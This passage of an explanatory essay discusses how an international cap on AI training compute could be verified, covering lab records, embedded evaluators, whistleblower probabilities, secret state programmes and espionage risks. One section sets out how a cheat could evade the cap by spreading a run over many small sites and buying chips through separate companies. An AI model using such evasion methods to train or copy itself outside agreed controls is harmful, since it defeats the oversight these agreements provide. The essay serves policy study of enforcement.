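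Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a run at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to respond by the time it opened. This timing assumes a ceiling near the size of today's largest runs. An outsider could break a ceiling of 10^24 with a few hundred chips, which it could install much faster. A longer notice period would keep members bound for longer after such a breach, but it would also give them more warning if a departing member meant to race.

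### Laboratories, cloud operators and secret programmes

Private companies do most large-scale AI training, so a government would mainly have to hold company managers to the limit. A laboratory director knows roughly how much compute a run will use, because it determines the bill. In this respect a cap on each run is easier to enforce at home than a national total of missiles or gas shells. A cloud operator, however, can count the chips it rents to a customer but may not know what the customer is using them for, or whether the customer is renting more from a competitor.

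In Daley's example, national law would require laboratories, cloud operators and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint body of the two countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove that someone had falsified a record or kept an unregistered chip than that a run had reached 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

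Amodei's proposed legislation would reach further into the companies. According to Parekh, a frontier developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Another rule would stop training when safety had not kept up with capability. Outside evaluators would work in the laboratories with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has accepted them voluntarily, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

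Evaluators would be well placed to check the waiting period, because they could see which model the staff were using and for what. A foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe them. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) objects that a domestic slowdown is too short in any case. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

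Employees could report what evaluators miss. An engineer can recognise an undeclared run or an unregistered cluster without knowing any national total. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential programmes that let a worker report a violation to the right body without publishing the company's secrets. They also cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. California's 2025 law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but a state law offers little to an engineer on a classified federal project.

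How much whistleblowers can help expose a secret run depends on how many people know about it and how freely they can speak. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. At the Soviet biological programme's rate of one report in about 80,000 person-years, the chance with 200 people would be about 0.25% a year.

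A secret state programme is the hardest case because it would have no outside evaluators and could buy its chips through the army. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they realise what is at stake. Other states would then have to rely on intelligence and on the difficulty of hiding purchases of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them.

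### Thinking longer, spreading out and spying

Limits on training compute may miss gains that come after training. A reasoning model often does better if it works on a question for longer, which uses more computing without a new training run. Daley accepts that this can add new capabilities, but defends the threshold as a warning sign that negotiators must expect to revise. The 16-chip limit would help, since it applies whatever the chips are used for, but the draft treaty lets monitored data centres keep running existing models at any scale.

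In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be enough if governments adopted it soon. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, its members would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be far more intrusive. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said models could not yet build their successors without people but might do so soon.

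A cheat could also spread a training run over many sites. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and every site would comply with the limit on unmonitored chips. In practice the run would take longer, because the sites would have to keep exchanging data over ordinary connections. It would also require more premises, more purchases and more people who might reveal it. A register of every chip would show that one buyer had acquired all 320, unless the cheat bought them through twenty companies. But if better training methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, after two years 36 chips could do what 320 do now, and three sites would be enough.

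Daley is most concerned about espionage. Training clusters may also serve intelligence agencies, armed forces and commercial customers. By checking chip lists, network traffic and the hours a cluster runs, a rival could learn how quickly the host country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. The rival could keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI. If the host releases less information to prevent this, its compliance is harder to confirm. Opponents at home can then demand stricter inspection, which makes the host more worried about spying.

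Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal whether a state is complying and very little else, and that let the host check what they have passed on. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would resist a hostile state. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to start joint tests before anyone negotiates a treaty. Seismologists took two decades to do this for nuclear testing. The tests would also have to show how quickly each method gives an answer, because if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the model is finished, its owners may already have copied it.
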